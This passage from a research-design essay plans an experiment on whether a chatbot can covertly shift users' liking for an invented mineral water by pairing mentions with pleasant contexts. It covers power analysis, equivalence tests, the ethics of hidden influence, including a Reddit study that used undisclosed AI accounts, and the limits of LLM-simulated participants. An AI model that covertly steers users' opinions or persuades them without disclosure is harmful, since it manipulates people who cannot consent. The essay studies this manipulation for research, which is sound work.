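The last column applies to a noisy measure such as a single IAT. Noise shrinks the observed effect to *d* × √0.50. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect, so the required sample doubles.

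Five groups of 1,570 require 7,850 people, or about 9,800 recruits if a fifth miss the follow-up. The notice experiment compares one difference with another, which doubles the required group size to 31.4 / d². Detecting whether the notice reduces the pairing effect by 0.10 SD would take 3,140 people in each of four subgroups. That is a good reason to run the notice experiment only after the first experiment has found an effect.

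Velez and colleagues estimated their effect of 0.034 SD from only 2,566 people, with a standard error of 0.018. Simply comparing final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.040. The smaller error presumably came from adjusting for participants' earlier opinions of UBI. Nobody has an earlier opinion of Brennick, but adjusting for how much participants like mineral water in general might help. If that liking correlated at 0.5 with the final rating, the adjustment would cut the required sample by a quarter (0.5²), from 1,570 to about 1,180 per group.

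Showing each participant both waters, one on the terrace and one at the printer, would reduce the required sample more. If people's ratings of the two waters correlated at 0.5, the pairing comparison would need about 785 people in total instead of 3,140. But the contrast between the two waters might make the pattern easier for participants to spot.

### When a null result counts as evidence

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it had too few participants, and researchers often confuse the two. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Nearly all of them based that claim on a result that was merely not statistically significant.

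In an *equivalence test*, researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.10 SD in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects of +0.10 SD or more and the other to rule out effects of −0.10 SD or less. If both tests succeed, the researchers can treat the true effect as too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10 SD.

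If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing both tests takes 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10², or 1,713 people per group. With that many, three possible results would lead to these conclusions:

| Observed effect | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD | −0.05 to 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.08 | smaller than the limit, perhaps zero |
| 0.06 SD | 0.00 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.13 | undecided |
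| 0.15 SD | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.22 | above zero, perhaps large enough to matter |

Larger samples allow a fourth outcome, an effect that is reliably above zero but still below the limit. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, describes such effects as "simply too small to care about". The effect of covert steering in the study by Velez and colleagues comes close to this case. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD, which is below a limit of 0.10 SD, though they did not set that limit.

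The limit is a judgement about how large an effect has to be to matter, and researchers sometimes have little to base it on. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used 0.10 SD because there were no comparable earlier results. For Brennick, it would be better to base the limit on purchases. If about half of users choose each water, 0.10 SD equals a change of 5 percentage points, or 5 million people for a company with 100 million users, which is hardly negligible. Ruling out a change of 1 point would require a limit of 0.02 SD and about 43,000 people per group.

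A null result for pairing also means little if participants skipped the inserted sentences. The reasons group provides a check. If "eight in ten tasters liked it" raises ratings there and mentioning the terrace doesn't raise them in the pairing group, participants were at least reading about Brennick.

### Artificial doses and helpful participants

Twenty mentions in two weeks of paid chores is an artificial dose, so the experiment can show whether pairing works in chatbot text at all, but not how much influence a company would gain in practice. If the equivalence test rules out a meaningful effect at this dose, occasional mentions are unlikely to have a larger one. If pairing works, the next step is a field trial like the one on UBI.

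Researchers could also randomise the number of mentions. Kurdi and Banaji found no difference between 4 and 24 pairings, but their participants watched all 24 in a row in less than 90 seconds. Mentions spread over two weeks might add up differently, or people might forget each one before the next.

Participants may also guess the study's purpose and try to help. This would distort the comparison only if they connected the terrace with the answer the researchers want. Someone who merely suspects that the study is about Brennick, and rates it highly to be obliging, is as likely to be in the neutral group as in the pleasant one. Researchers can check for this distortion by telling a separate group the opposite hypothesis, as Nudler and colleagues did.

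### The ethics of covert influence

People cannot consent to a specific hidden influence without learning what it is, but they can agree to join a study in which a chatbot may try to influence them. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone to whom the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. Akbulut and colleagues added a compulsory quiz to their debriefing to check that people understood it.

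In an experiment on Reddit, researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with members of the forum r/ChangeMyView without their consent, and stopped after moderators, users and the site's administrators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments those accounts posted, argues that such experiments can harm a community as well as individuals, and that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult the community first. The Brennick chatbot avoids this harm to a community by talking to each participant privately.

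Researchers also cannot tell participants the truth until the follow-up is over. Even then, the debriefing may not undo the effect, since pairings can influence people who know that they mean nothing. This is a strong argument for using an invented water, because nobody can find Brennick in a shop after the study, and any remaining fondness for it does them no harm. The delay would be much harder to defend for a medicine or a political party, and results for mineral water may not carry over to either. Researchers should also send the debriefing to people who dropped out, and let anyone withdraw their data.

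### Whether simulated users could replace people

Using language models to simulate users would remove the ethical problem and most of the cost. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a study in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 or higher with the real effects in 70 survey experiments. A high correlation shows that a model can rank effects well, but the model could still get the size of any one of them wrong.

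Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested that second ability. They had three language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. The simulated answers matched the real ones nearly as well as predictions from ordinary regression models did. But the language models misjudged the effects of the interventions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the regression models' error. A pairing effect of 4 points would be too small to detect reliably with an error that large.

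The prompts that brought individual simulated answers closest to the real ones increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine cases. The errors were largest for actions. Belief and action correlated at only 0.11 in people, but at 0.39 or more in one model's simulated answers. A simulation might therefore exaggerate how far liking Brennick leads people to choose it. All three models were small, and the newer models that have overtaken them may do better.

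Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, identify a problem that more realistic answers would not necessarily solve. A model playing a person uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out about that person. After reading about lunches on a terrace, it may start to play someone who travels often and enjoys good food. The two groups then contain different kinds of simulated people, even though both started from the same description.

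Their remedy starts with questions whose answers the chatbot could not have changed, such as whether the user took a beach holiday last year. If 60% of simulated users in the pleasant group say yes but 45% in the neutral group do, the two groups probably no longer represent the same kinds of people. Adding holiday habits to the original character description may then help. Lin and colleagues found that details relevant to the experiment reduced the bias, but less relevant ones sometimes increased it.

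*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated people changed their minds the way real people did only when they started with realistic opinions. In the advice experiment by Shen and colleagues, models' predictions of how far each person's belief would move correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real shifts, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the shifts.

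Simulated users can still find faults in the software and help the raters search for hidden reasons. Researchers need to compare simulated users' responses with those of people in an experiment before relying on them to estimate the effect of pairing.
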